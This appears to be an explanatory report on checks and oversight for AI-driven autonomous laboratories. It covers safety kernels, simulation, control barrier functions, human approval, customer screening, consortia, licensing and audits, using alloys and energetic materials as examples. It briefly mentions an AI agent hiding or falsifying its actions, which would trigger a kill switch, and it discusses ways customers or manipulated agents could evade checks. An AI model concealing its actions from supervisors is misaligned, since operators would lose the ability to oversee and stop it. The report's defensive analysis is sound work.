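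These error rates would also vary between laboratories. A classifier designed for ordinary conversations might flag almost all the work of an explosives laboratory, where nearly every request mentions explosives, but never raise an alarm at an alloy laboratory. In both places it would make more sense to compare each request with the laboratory's approved project. An authorised propellant study could then proceed without interruption until an agent asked for an ingredient or a measurement outside the approved plan.

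## What can be checked between the agent's plan and the machines?

Comparing an agent's requests with an approved project helps only if something stops the machines when the two don't match. Software and people can check the goal, the materials, the predicted course of the experiment and the state of the equipment before and during a run. Most of these checks are designed to prevent accidents, and a few have worked on real machines, but they reveal very little about an experiment's purpose.

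Suppose a furniture company asks a laboratory agent how quickly a new wood glue sets at different temperatures. The agent plans to warm a sample in a vial whose seal leaks above 80 °C.

### A permitted operating region

*Safe-SDL*, a safety architecture proposed in February 2026, addresses what it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", which arises because an AI system can write a command that is valid code but dangerous when a machine carries it out. The proposal divides the laboratory's software into three layers. AI models plan experiments in the top layer, a "safety kernel" in the middle layer accepts or rejects each plan, and the bottom layer controls the hardware and enforces its own limits. A fault in one layer should then not be enough to cause an accident.

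The kernel needs a precise description of what it may accept. *Safe-SDL* borrows one from self-driving cars, which may have permission to drive themselves only on certain roads or in certain weather. In a laboratory, the state x is a list of numbers that records temperatures, pressures, robot positions, stocks of materials and progress through the procedure. X is the set of all possible states. The permitted operating region C is

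C = {x ∈ X : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}.

Each of the m functions cᵢ expresses one rule, and a state satisfies the rule if the function's value is zero or less. The function for the seal rule is c₁(x) = T − 80, where T is the temperature of the glue in °C. At 70 °C its value is −10, so the sample is within the limit.

A state can obey every rule and still be doomed. If a reaction at 79 °C is heating itself faster than the equipment can cool it, it will soon pass 80 °C whatever anyone does. *Safe-SDL* therefore also defines a safe set S, made up of states from which the controller can keep the laboratory inside the permitted region:

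S = {x ∈ X : h(x) ≥ 0}.

The function h measures the remaining safety margin. If there are several limits, each has its own function hⱼ, and a state is safe only if none of them is negative. For glue that produces no heat, h(x) = 80 − T is enough.

These definitions cover only written rules. *Safe-SDL* lists incidents from existing laboratories, including robot collisions, mistaken ingredients and reactions that overheated under AI-recommended conditions. It attributes such incidents mainly to incomplete rules, missing sensors and poorly checked AI procedures.

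### Goals, materials and compatibility

The glue project would begin with a permitted objective. In Liu and colleagues' Toronto laboratory, the limits the researcher approves include the objective and the measure of success. Software can enforce a list of methods or samples exactly, but it can't check whether a written objective is true. The objective restricts the agent only if it is tied to particular instruments and a particular score.

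The agent's commands can also come from a fixed menu. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that offers an agent only commands that engineers have reviewed. Each command does one clearly defined thing, such as dispensing a stated volume. Before a command reaches the hardware, the software checks that it exists, has the right inputs and uses values within range. The agent can't rewrite the device's code during an experiment. It may help write new commands between experiments, but someone has to review them before they are added to the menu. This rule would be sensible for laboratories that add procedures by themselves, because it would keep the menu an accurate guide to what the laboratory can do.

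An allow-list of materials would let the agent use only the glue and a cleaning solvent. In *Safe-SDL*, the kernel enforces the list, but it relies on the inventory record to identify what is in each bottle. A container that had been mislabelled, accidentally or deliberately, would pass.

Compatibility rules cover combinations of approved materials. A list of 50 materials has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, so chemists could plausibly review every pair but not every larger group. A table of forbidden pairs would miss a hazard that needs three ingredients.

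*Safe-SDL* reports that ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals. The agent also uses official hazard classes to warn about or block syntheses likely to produce energetic materials. A blanket block suits a general chemistry laboratory, but an authorised explosives laboratory would have to turn it off. The block also wouldn't stop work on alloys, because they don't belong to an explosive hazard class.

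### Simulation and the six-phase transaction

*Safe-SDL* treats each laboratory operation as a transaction that either completes fully or doesn't happen. Its protocol, CRUTD, has six phases and is named after the first five.

| Phase | What happens | In the glue experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create | The agent requests a change, and the software logs the request and the reasoning behind it | Warm the sample from 70 °C to 78 °C |
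| Read | The software reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings | The heater is free and the sample is at 70 °C |
| Undergo | A simulation runs through the whole change | The predicted temperature peaks at 78 °C |
| Test | The software compares the simulation with the permitted region and the safe set | The peak is below 80 °C, so the plan passes |
| Do | The machines act, and the software stops them if the readings depart too far from the prediction | The heater warms the sample |
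| Confirm | The software checks the final state and releases the equipment | The sample is at 78 °C and the heater is free again |

The simulation checks intermediate states as well as the final one. If it had shown the temperature overshooting to 82 °C before settling at 78 °C, the plan would have failed. A failure during testing or execution cancels the transaction and leaves a record. Unlike a bank transfer, however, the setting of glue can't be reversed, so the problem has to be caught before the fifth phase.

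*Safe-SDL* illustrates this with an agent that planned to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted a dangerous jump in temperature, the kernel rejected the plan, and the agent proposed a slower addition, which passed. The paper calls this a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or give measurements from it, and it leaves results from deployed systems to later versions. The episode is better read as an explanation of the design than as a test of it.

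Better evidence comes from a Google paper, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026). It describes VERID, which keeps a running digital copy of a laboratory and blocks commands to the robots until those commands have passed a simulated run. An agent once planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the agent used seven instead.

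VERID's simulator tracked volumes but not settling, so it missed a problem in a series of dilutions. Each step should have carried half the dye forward, but about 70% went through, mainly because dense dye had settled at the bottom of the wells. The agent noticed the odd results and suspected poor mixing, and a person worked out the cause from video. VERID also has rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals, but these experiments could not test them because they used only food colouring and water.

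Simulation is likely to be weakest for new energetic materials, which matter most here. *Safe-SDL* says that unfamiliar reactions may need pessimistic assumptions about heat until experiments provide better data. Nearly every candidate in a search for new energetic materials is unfamiliar, so the simulator would have to reject most of them or rely on guesses.

### Human approval as a technical step

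Approval restrains an agent only if the machines cannot start without it. In Toronto, the software submits nothing for a campaign until the researcher clicks "Approve". Osprey, an existing system that *Safe-SDL* presents as a model, also requires approval of the whole plan before any hardware moves. The plan lists each step's dependencies and the system's confidence that the step is safe.

*Safe-SDL* would require fewer human approvals as a laboratory built up a good record. At level 1 on its scale of 0 to 5, a person approves every step. At level 3, the system works by itself within strict limits while someone stands by. It moves up from level 2 to level 3 after enough incident-free operations, "typically hundreds", and drops back automatically after an incident.

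A laboratory that has completed 300 runs without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as 1% per run (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That rate may be acceptable if the incident is a glue spill, but not if it is an explosion.

*Safe-SDL* warns that human oversight could shrink to a "rubber-stamp function" as systems become faster and more complicated, and recommends showing people the anomalies and decisions instead of every routine reading. This is good advice for preventing accidents, but a reviewer looking for misuse might need the routine readings too, because a sensitive project may contain no anomalies.

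### A limit that works while the machine runs

A plan can pass every earlier check and still go wrong once the heater is on. *Safe-SDL* therefore puts a further check in the hardware controller, using a technique from control theory called a control barrier function. It starts with a model of how the laboratory changes:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, and u is the control input, such as the heater setting. The term f(x) is the change that would happen without any input, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of input. The controller allows an input only if

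∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇h(x) describes how the safety margin h responds to a small change in each part of the state, so the first two terms add up to the margin's rate of change. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin grows, so the margin can shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive rate constant.

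If the agent requests an input u_AI that breaks the condition, the controller replaces it with u*, the allowed input that minimizes the squared distance from the request, ‖u − u_AI‖². If there are several limits, u* must satisfy the condition for every hⱼ.

In the glue experiment, the limit is 80 °C, the sample is at 70 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. Let u be the heating rate in °C per minute, and ignore heat lost to the room. Then f = 0 and g = 1. The margin h = 80 − T falls by one degree for every degree of heating, so ∇h = −1. The condition becomes

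−u + 0.1 × (80 − 70) ≥ 0, so u ≤ 1.

If the agent requests 3 °C per minute at 70 °C, the controller allows only 1 °C per minute. It allows 0.5 °C per minute at 75 °C and 0.1 °C per minute at 79 °C. Even if the agent kept requesting 3 °C per minute, the temperature after t minutes would be at most 80 − 10e^(−0.1t), which is 76.3 °C after 10 minutes and 79.5 °C after half an hour. The temperature would always stay below 80 °C, whereas without the controller it would reach 80 °C in 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

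Setting γ to 0.5 per minute would be faster but leave less time to recover from a bad sensor reading, because the controller would allow the full 3 °C per minute until the sample reached 74 °C.

The mathematical guarantee also depends on the model being right and the equipment being strong enough. Suppose the sample's temperature may rise by at most 1 °C per minute. If the sample heats itself by 0.4 °C per minute, the heater may add only 0.6 °C per minute. If it heats itself by 2 °C per minute, the equipment must cool it by at least 1 °C per minute, which a heater alone cannot do. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that the method works only where the controls have enough influence over the hazard.

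Barrier functions are poorly suited to energetic materials because no heater setting will stop a sample once it starts releasing its stored energy. For very fast processes, *Safe-SDL* recommends protections that don't rely on software, such as limiting the total energy present and fitting pressure-relief devices. With energetic materials, keeping samples small and away from people probably does more for safety than any barrier function.

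### Monitoring and records

Conditions can change after a plan is approved. Yang and colleagues give the example of a machine with a spinning rotor, whose hazard depends on what is inside and whether the rotor is sealed. The machine's ordinary control software reports neither, so the laboratory has to record both separately and check them just before the run.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind *Safe-SDL*, proposes checking time-dependent rules during long waits, while a sample heats, reacts or cools. If the measurements became unreliable or the safety margin too small, the system would block further actions or shut down in a planned way. Its log would link every proposal, decision, command and response, so an investigator could tell whether the agent made a bad proposal, the software blocked a reasonable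 one or the machine broke. However, Zhang and colleagues say that systematic hardware and safety validation is still to be done, and that their tests should answer, among other questions, whether the checks can contain faults.

Some working systems already keep detailed records. VERID stores the state of the laboratory before, during and after each block of commands, along with video and a log that links each line of code to the machine's actions. Ren and colleagues' software similarly links protocols, samples, measurements and commands.

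A complete record can still be wrong about the chemistry. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued with the wrong material. The developers responded by adding a second kind of measurement, which anyone screening the results would also need.

### Why not leave safety to the model?

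These checks would be less necessary if AI models reliably noticed hazards. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety in *LabSafety Bench*, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. In open-ended tasks based on the scenarios, models had to list the hazards or predict what would follow from a particular unsafe action.

The models did much better on multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4o getting 87% of the text-only ones right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on predicting consequences, but no model reached 70% on identifying hazards. The models were good at naming common hazards but on average covered only 53% of the expected points about improper operation. This weakness is worrying in a laboratory agent, which has to operate equipment.

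GPT-4o-mini, a small model, got the highest score for identifying hazards, 68%, because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o scored higher. Giving the models general safety documents to consult didn't reliably help. It lowered the accuracy of several leading models, perhaps because the extra text distracted them from the details of the scenario.

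*Safe-SDL* concludes from these results that safety mechanisms outside the model are "essential rather than optional". It reports no new scores. The published scores support its premise that the models of the time missed too many hazards to work unsupervised. They don't show that simulation or a barrier function would catch those hazards, because Zhou and colleagues tested the models' answers and did not test any laboratories.

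The models are also old. Laboratories now use much stronger ones, such as the Claude Opus 5 agent in Toronto. *Labference* (2026) mentions a newer benchmark, LABSHIELD, which tests whether models recognise hazards and plan around them. But the case for outside checks rests only partly on old scores. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard, whereas a false sentence is merely undesirable. A check that takes little effort and fails for different reasons than the model does would be worth having even if the model were very good.

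*LabSafety Bench* concerns accidents such as fires, spills and electric shocks, so a model could get a perfect score and still help a customer who lied about an experiment's purpose.

### Separating reading from acting

In the Toronto system built by Liu and colleagues, the agent can freely read its project's records, check the instrument's status, search the literature and analyse data. Requests that would change the state of the laboratory must go through separate services, which either carry them out or refuse them.

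A request to measure a sample passes through several checks in order. Software on the laboratory's server first checks the emergency stop, the agent's permission to act and the approved limits of the campaign. The next service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project that the researcher may use. A third service, on the computer that controls the instrument, checks that the method is on the approved list and that no one else is using the machine. After submission, the system checks whether the run has started.

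The agent can't approve its own campaign, delete records or edit the history of its actions. The last restriction is especially useful for security, because without it the agent could alter the log that investigators rely on.

The checks refused or deferred 12 requests during the campaign. Nine never left the server, and the instrument's computer stopped the other three. None involved an unapproved method or an attempt to exceed the measurement limit, so the campaign is evidence that the agent stayed within those limits, but not that they would have held if it had tried to break them. The emergency stop was never used in the physical campaign either. It is designed to prevent new measurements but let one in progress finish, which is fine for a chemical analysis but might not be for an overheating reaction.

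Requiring approval for actions but not for reading guards against accidents better than misuse. Reading a file can't start a fire, so it makes sense to let the agent do it without approval. But for an alloy, the data can matter more than the sample, so a laboratory doing sensitive work would have to require permission for some kinds of reading. The Toronto system has some of the controls this would need, since it limits each user to their own projects and logs what the agent does.

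### A safe plan can have a harmful purpose

Suppose two customers send a metals laboratory the same plan to melt a series of alloys, heat-treat them and measure their strength at high temperatures. One customer makes power-station turbines, and the other is secretly buying for a missile programme. A check that considers only the plan and the state of the laboratory must give both the same answer. A better simulator or a stricter barrier condition couldn't tell them apart either, because the state x doesn't include who will use the results.

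Good safety checks can even help the second customer by preventing ruined samples, broken equipment and injuries that would slow the project. With explosives, they also remove some of the danger that deters amateurs.

Safety checks ignore purpose, but they can still prevent some misuse of energetic materials. A general chemistry laboratory that can't handle these materials safely should refuse all work with them, including work intended to cause harm. But a laboratory built for energetic materials would accept the work, and its results would be more useful to someone planning harm. Safety checks don't provide even this limited protection for alloys, because melting and testing them is ordinary work for a metals laboratory.

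Most research in this area is about accidents. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), for example, calls for safeguards against accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to their system to assess hazards before a campaign is approved. This would fill a gap but wouldn't assess the campaign's purpose. *Safe-SDL* does discuss misuse. Besides its approved materials, it proposes "Knowledge Boundaries" that would block the synthesis of legally controlled compounds. It doesn't report testing either measure against someone trying to get around it.

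### What could help to check the purpose

Restricting an agent's goals would make it harder to use an approved project as cover for a different one. The turbine customer's approval could specify the family of alloys, the measurements and the score to optimise. The laboratory could also cap the score, so that alloys exceeding what a turbine needs would score no higher. The search might still produce such alloys by chance, but it would no longer optimise for them. These restrictions would force the customer to commit to a specific story that someone could check, though they would not expose a false story that matched the plan.

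Limiting a laboratory's inventory would help more with energetic materials than with alloys. A laboratory can't use an ingredient it doesn't stock, and it can't produce much from small amounts. *Safe-SDL* proposes turning the stock limits in fire codes into rules that the kernel enforces. For security, the limits would also have to apply to each customer's total use over time, because many small experiments can add up to a large amount. For alloys, a small sample is enough, so limiting stocks would achieve little unless a metal were excluded completely.

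Reviewing accumulated results is the most promising of these measures for alloys, because their relevance to weapons may become clear only after testing. A reviewer could compare the trend in a customer's results with the stated purpose and pause the project if, for example, alloys meant for turbines kept improving in ways that turbines don't need. *Safe-SDL* describes assessing whole research programmes, rather than single experiments, as an unsolved problem.

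All of these are still proposals as far as misuse is concerned, although researchers have built some of the parts.

| Measure | What researchers have tried | What remains untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted goals | An agent worked within approved methods, samples and limits (Liu and colleagues) | Whether the limits hold against deliberate misuse, and whether capping the score works |
| Approved materials | Proposed, with no test reported (*Safe-SDL*) | Whether the list withstands mislabelling or a manipulated agent |
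| Limited inventories | Software tracked volumes of dye and water from one run to the next (Delley and colleagues) | Whether limits on total use would prevent misuse |
| Review of accumulated results | Software kept detailed records of each run (Delley and colleagues) | Whether reviewers would notice a project drifting towards a sensitive material |

Testing these checks needn't involve anything dangerous. A laboratory could declare one shade of food colouring forbidden, ask a team to try to obtain it under a false pretext, and count how often the checks stop them.

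## Who could oversee these laboratories, and by what means?

A laboratory could run the food-colouring test on itself and tell nobody the result. Its checks are more likely to protect other people if an outside body can inspect them or controls something the laboratory needs, such as money, materials or a licence. The table compares the main candidates for this role.

| Who acts | What they can see | Main cost | What they miss |
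| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University review committee | The researchers, the sponsor and the planned work | Delay before a project starts | Companies, and changes after approval |
| Research funder | Proposals and progress reports | Extra conditions on grants | Privately funded work |
| Laboratory operator | Instructions, materials and results on its own equipment | Trained reviewers and secure records | Work done elsewhere, and later use of the results |
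| Cloud laboratory consortium | Customers and warnings that members share | A secure shared service | Laboratories that don't join or have no outside customers |
| Supplier | Orders and delivery addresses | Checks on many ordinary orders | What the buyer makes |
| Licensing authority | Applications, and any records it demands | Fees, delay and specialist officials | Unlicensed work, and events between inspections |
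| Outside auditor | A sample of records, and its own test results | Fees and access to confidential data | Most individual experiments |
| Incident-reporting body | Events that laboratories notice and report | Investigators, and legal protection for those who report | Whatever nobody notices |

### Universities and funders

A university is well placed to ask about purpose, because it employs the researcher and usually knows who is paying. Many American universities already have staff who handle export licences, so they could review sensitive materials projects without creating a new bureaucracy. A metallurgist who wants an agent to search for heat-resistant alloys could answer a page of questions about the sponsor, the target performance and who will receive the data.

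This review happens only once, on paper, and six months later the agent may be working on something quite different. A committee that meets monthly can't keep up with a laboratory that runs every night, so the approval should list the changes that would require a new approval, such as a new sponsor or a new class of ingredient.

Funders can reach many universities at once by attaching the same condition to every grant, as the new American policy on synthetic DNA does. They can also act before some of the equipment is built. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a Department of Energy call for robotic test beds at the national laboratories, in addition to the planned network of programmable cloud laboratories. Requiring customer records and agent permissions at this stage is much cheaper than adding them later. But grant conditions don't bind privately funded companies.

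### Duties on the operator

Tobias and Wahab put most of the responsibility on the laboratory's operators, who should approve plans and code and have alarms for unauthorised access and the unexpected production of hazardous materials. A supervisor should be able to stop any experiment with a "kill switch" if there is evidence of malicious behaviour, including an AI system trying to hide or falsify what it is doing. The operator should then report the event to the authorities. Tobias and Wahab also ask developers to provide visual symbols and plain-language summaries so that reviewers can understand what they are approving.

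These recommendations address accidents and misbehaving agents better than they address dishonest customers. Tobias and Wahab's list of what a reviewer should consider covers chemical hazards, spills, biological sequences and waste disposal, but not who the customer is or what the results are for. A reviewer who followed it could approve the secret missile buyer's alloy plan.

Ross King, who led the work on the robot scientists Adam and Eve, deals more directly with misuse in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. He proposes layers of safeguards, so that the failure of one doesn't expose everything the system can do. Grouped by who would probably act, they are:

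- Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release and give fuller access only to verified users with verified purposes.
- Institutions review dual-use projects, keep and audit logs, and require a person to authorise high-risk experiments.
- Laboratories fit physical interlocks and restrict what an AI system may buy or synthesise by itself.
- Suppliers screen orders.
- Everyone involved reports incidents and limits the release of exceptionally dangerous procedures.

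As with a second review of flagged requests, multiple checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Three checks that all rely on the same letter from an employer are little better than one if the letter is forged, so an institution should find out where each check gets its information before relying on the number of checks.

King also wants every institution to draw up a "responsibility map" before an autonomous system starts work. It would name the people who may authorise, monitor and suspend each class of experiment, investigate failures and report incidents. This would have helped in the four-country turbine project, where nobody had clearly decided to send the agent's plan. A map costs almost nothing to draw up, but it is useful only if the named people have the time and authority to act.

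King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people assisted by AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were most common in decision-making tasks, and approving an experiment is such a task. The meta-analysis was not specifically about laboratory security, but it is a good reason to test human reviewers with planted cases instead of assuming that their approval adds protection.

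### A cloud laboratory consortium

Cloud laboratories could form a consortium to agree on customer checks and warn each other about suspicious applicants. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe this proposal, which comes from a 2024 RAND paper and is modelled on how companies that make synthetic DNA regulate themselves.

Most of the benefit comes from sharing refusals. Suppose each laboratory detects 80% of dishonest customers, and one such customer applies to five laboratories in turn. If the laboratories decide independently, the customer's chance of being accepted somewhere is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the first refusal alerts the other four and they all act on it, the chance falls to 20%. One laboratory that neither joins nor checks its customers would undo the benefit, so wide coverage matters more than elegant rules. With so few providers (RAND's survey covered 15 organisations), near-complete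 coverage seems achievable, at least among established companies.

Sharing warnings about customers also spreads mistakes. If one laboratory wrongly refuses an honest start-up, all the others could refuse it too. Competition law may also limit how far rival companies can agree to turn away the same customer. A laboratory that receives a shared warning should therefore examine the customer more closely rather than refuse automatically, and the customer needs a way to appeal.

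Members could also share a few explosives engineers and metallurgists whom none of them could afford to employ alone. This might be the consortium's most useful service to small providers.

*Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports a plan for another consortium, which would build self-driving laboratories around US Department of Energy facilities. Workshop participants recommended human supervision of crucial decisions and AI tools to detect dangerous conditions or malicious intent. They also thought they had about three years to show results and secure long-term funding. A body under that pressure would be an awkward choice to decide which customers to refuse, so the security consortium should probably be separate.

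### Suppliers and licences

Supplier checks work best for listed explosives precursors. They are much weaker for common metal powders and for laboratories that buy stock on behalf of many customers. Limits on purchases by AI systems would at least keep a person involved. For example, a supplier could require a named employee to confirm any order an AI agent places for a listed material. This would take a few minutes and identify someone who could be questioned later.

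A licence can cover a facility, a project or a transfer of information. Laws already require licences for explosives sites and for some exports, so the new question is whether a laboratory should need a licence because it is autonomous. Licensing all autonomous laboratories would be hard to justify, since most make things like battery materials and adhesives. A narrower licence could apply to those that process energetic materials, or test alloys in controlled classes, for outside customers. It could require them to check those customers and keep records by project.

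The licence would also have to cover the whole system, as King argues, because a model that seems safe can become dangerous when someone connects it to purchasing systems or laboratory equipment. He would ask for a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use, with independent evaluation and periodic reassessment. A laboratory would gain more autonomy after proving reliable with less. This is sensible, but reassessment at fixed intervals would be too slow for a laboratory that can add its own procedures, so a major new capability should also trigger a reassessment.

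Licensing authorities can demand records that a consortium could only request. They would need staff who understand both metallurgy and AI agents, but export licensing offices are already understaffed. Outreach would be a cheaper first step. Brockmann and colleagues examine how export-control officials can reach newcomers to biotechnology, from start-ups to do-it-yourself biologists, and materials research has similar newcomers.

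### Audits and incident reports

An outside auditor is unlikely to catch a small harmful project by reading records at random. If 10 experiments in 10,000 belonged to such a project, a random sample of 200 would have only about an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor would still have to recognise it.

Auditors are better at finding out whether a laboratory's checks work. With management's permission, they could submit harmless test projects under false pretexts without warning the reviewers. If a laboratory stopped all of 20 such projects, its true detection rate might still be as low as 83% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval), but the result would be much better evidence that the checks work than a written policy.

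The auditor's independence also matters, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Tomašev and colleagues address a similar problem in their proposal for a market where AI agents check each other's scientific findings. They suggest assigning checkers at random and hiding whose work they are checking. A laboratory visit can't be anonymous, but a consortium or regulator could still assign the auditors.

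Incident reporting would help laboratories learn from failures that they would otherwise not disclose. The reports should include near misses, such as an agent that requested a forbidden ingredient or a customer who withdrew when asked about the end user. Pooling the reports would show whether people were trying the same trick at several laboratories, and would begin to fill the gap in evidence on misuse. Many countries already have authorities that take reports of accidents and of suspicious purchases of explosives precursors. There is no obvious equivalent for a suspicious alloy project that has not yet involved an export, so a government would need to name one.

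Laboratories will report little if each report could bring a lawsuit or bad publicity. Legal protection for good-faith reports, which Peresson and Stadler propose for DNA suppliers, would suit materials laboratories too. Officials would also have to interpret the number of reports carefully, because a laboratory that files many may be better at noticing problems.

### Milestones M17 and M18

The July 2026 roadmap by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues contains two governance milestones. M17, targeted for the roadmap's first year, which would end around July 2027, is screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment. M18, targeted for the second year, is a system of identity and governance for agents that work across institutions.

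M18 addresses the objection that, under nearly every option above, each provider sees only its part of a project. One company may run the agent, another melt the metal and a third test it. It would help if the agent carried a signed delegation, a digital permission that names the person or institution it acts for and what it may do. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest that a delegation could expire after a single action, and note that some commercial systems already work this way. If the delegation also included a project number, the testing laboratory could ask who made the sample and why, and refuse any sample that arrived with no history.

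A dishonest customer could still register two halves of a project under different names. Tomašev and colleagues propose logging every step of a research project in a tamper-resistant record, mainly to assign credit and payment. Investigators could use such a record to link the two halves, but only if they had a reason to compare them. The record would also contain trade secrets and perhaps controlled data, so a sensible company would not let its competitors read it.

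The screening milestone (M17) comes before the identity milestone (M18), but a laboratory can't properly screen an agent's customer until it knows who that customer is. Laboratories could start M17 with human customers and their own staff, then add outside agents once the identity rules exist.

The roadmap also gives each of the two milestones only a short title and a target year, with no test for deciding when a laboratory has met it. Its summary of the first year's work omits screening. The milestones are voluntary commitments that any programme may adopt, so they will matter only if a funder or a group of laboratories turns them into requirements.

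### Do the government commitments of 2026 cover these laboratories?

Some US government efforts address self-driving laboratories, but as something to build rather than oversee. The Genesis Mission's list of 26 national challenges includes AI-driven autonomous laboratories, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency treats AI-driven experimentation as a national security capability, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues. The mission's consortium has working groups on robotics, data, models and computing. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues match these groups with four of their own seven themes, but not with the security and governance theme.

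In 2026, the US National Security Agency published security guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. The agency warned that letting agents discover new tools without verification could spread the damage from a compromised component. The guidance is relevant to laboratories that use the protocol, but it concerns software and does not cover checking the purpose of an experiment.

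No 2026 government commitment on AI appears to explicitly require autonomous laboratories to screen work on explosives, propellants or alloys. A general promise to test or audit AI models would apply to the model's developer, but might not cover the laboratory that connects the model to a furnace.

### Voluntary standards or legal duties?

One argument for voluntary standards is that laboratories can agree on customer checks within months, revise them when they fail and apply them in several countries at once. Another is that nobody yet knows how to screen an alloy project well, so a law written now might lock in a bad method. Tobias and Wahab roughly agree, suggesting that technical safeguards should become standard, and possibly compulsory, once they have proved effective.

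The history of DNA synthesis screening provides the best reply. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the industry consortium introduced its screening recommendations in 2009 and the US government followed with its own in 2010. Smaller suppliers were still screening inconsistently in 2024. Waiting for proof that safeguards work can also become an excuse, because a laboratory that doesn't have to test its safeguards may never produce that proof.

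Supporters of legal duties argue that dishonest customers will look for the provider that asks the fewest questions. A law covers that provider too and stops it from undercutting the others. It can also protect people who report suspicions and let officials see records held by several companies.

A legal duty to "screen" without an agreed standard might produce little except paperwork. A laboratory could be punished for approving an alloy that its regulator later judged sensitive, or lose customers by refusing too many requests. Companies would then have good reason to oppose the law or comply only superficially.

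A proposed American rule on cloud computing offers a compromise, in which the law would set a default and companies with a better system could use that instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* explains that, in January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to run a programme to identify foreign customers. A company could win an exemption by following security best practices, and the department suggested a consortium for sharing data while preserving privacy.

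Laboratories would need a different version of this bargain. For alloys, the customer's identity may be more informative than anything in the experiment, so laboratories should have to check it. Legislators could reasonably require identity checks, project records and incident reports for sensitive work now, because people already know how to do all three. Methods for judging the materials are much less developed and could stay voluntary until someone has tested them.

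### Private equipment and small laboratories

Strict rules for cloud laboratories could push some customers to buy their own machines. This would be a bad outcome because, as Tobias and Wahab point out, commercial cloud laboratories have reputations to protect and are likely to be better guarded against misuse than unattended equipment elsewhere. Open designs for simple robots already exist, and no consortium can withdraw them.

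The objection is strongest for ordinary liquid chemistry, because cheap robots are of little use for metals or explosives, and explosives laws also apply to private sites. The main gap in oversight is a metals company with its own furnaces and test equipment. It has no outside customers to check and may need no licence until it exports something. A rule that applied only to cloud laboratories would not cover such a company, so any legal duty should depend on the work and the equipment, whether or not the laboratory sells its services.

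Private laboratories would still have to review themselves. A built-in check like the one in the new DNA policy for benchtop synthesizers would not work for a furnace, because a furnace receives no description of the product that software could compare with a list. Random audits of the few sites with the most sensitive equipment would probably achieve more than software locks on every robot.

Small laboratories have a fair complaint about the cost of compliance, because a rule that merely inconveniences a large provider could ruin a university group. Suppose a part-time reviewer and secure records cost $60,000 a year, an invented figure. That is a tenth of what one customer pays for a cloud laboratory subscription at Tobias and Wahab's prices, but three-quarters of their estimate for maintaining a laboratory for a year.

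Most kinds of work should be exempt from full review, but laboratories should not be exempt just because they are small, since a small sample may be all that a weapons programme needs. A group studying battery electrolytes might sign a short annual declaration and report any change of field, while even a small group studying propellants would need a full review. Shared reviewers, paid for by funders or a consortium, would reduce the cost for small groups that do sensitive work.

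### Authorised access for defence laboratories

Defence laboratories do this work lawfully, so the rules should allow authorised access instead of banning the work, and laboratories need a way to prove that a particular project has permission.

AI companies already restrict public access to some biological capabilities without removing them entirely. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not make protein design and other research-biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model. In the same week, the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs.

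Under a similar arrangement for energetic materials, the government office sponsoring the research could confirm to the AI provider that a named team at a named site had approval for a class of work until a certain date. The provider would then remove the relevant refusals for that team only. Inside the laboratory, software would still restrict the agent to the approved ingredients, methods and quantities, and security-cleared staff would review the logs. The provider would not need to see the results, which may be classified, but it should be able to suspend access if the sponsor withdrew its approval or someone stole the team's credentials.

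Permission should be granted to individual projects rather than whole institutions. Texas A&M, Purdue and Johns Hopkins all do defence research, but they also have thousands of students and staff who aren't involved in it. A campus-wide exemption would give all of them access that only a few people need.

Authorised accounts would be attractive targets for spies and would do little to stop an insider on the approved team. An agency that wants faster results also has a conflict of interest when it decides how closely to supervise the work. An inspector with the right clearance and no stake in the programme could audit both the laboratory and the sponsor, and publish the number of serious incidents without describing the materials.

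Foreign defence laboratories are a harder problem because an AI provider or equipment maker with customers in several countries would have to decide whose authorisation to accept. Even a genuine letter from a defence ministry may come from a government that other countries are trying to keep from building missiles.
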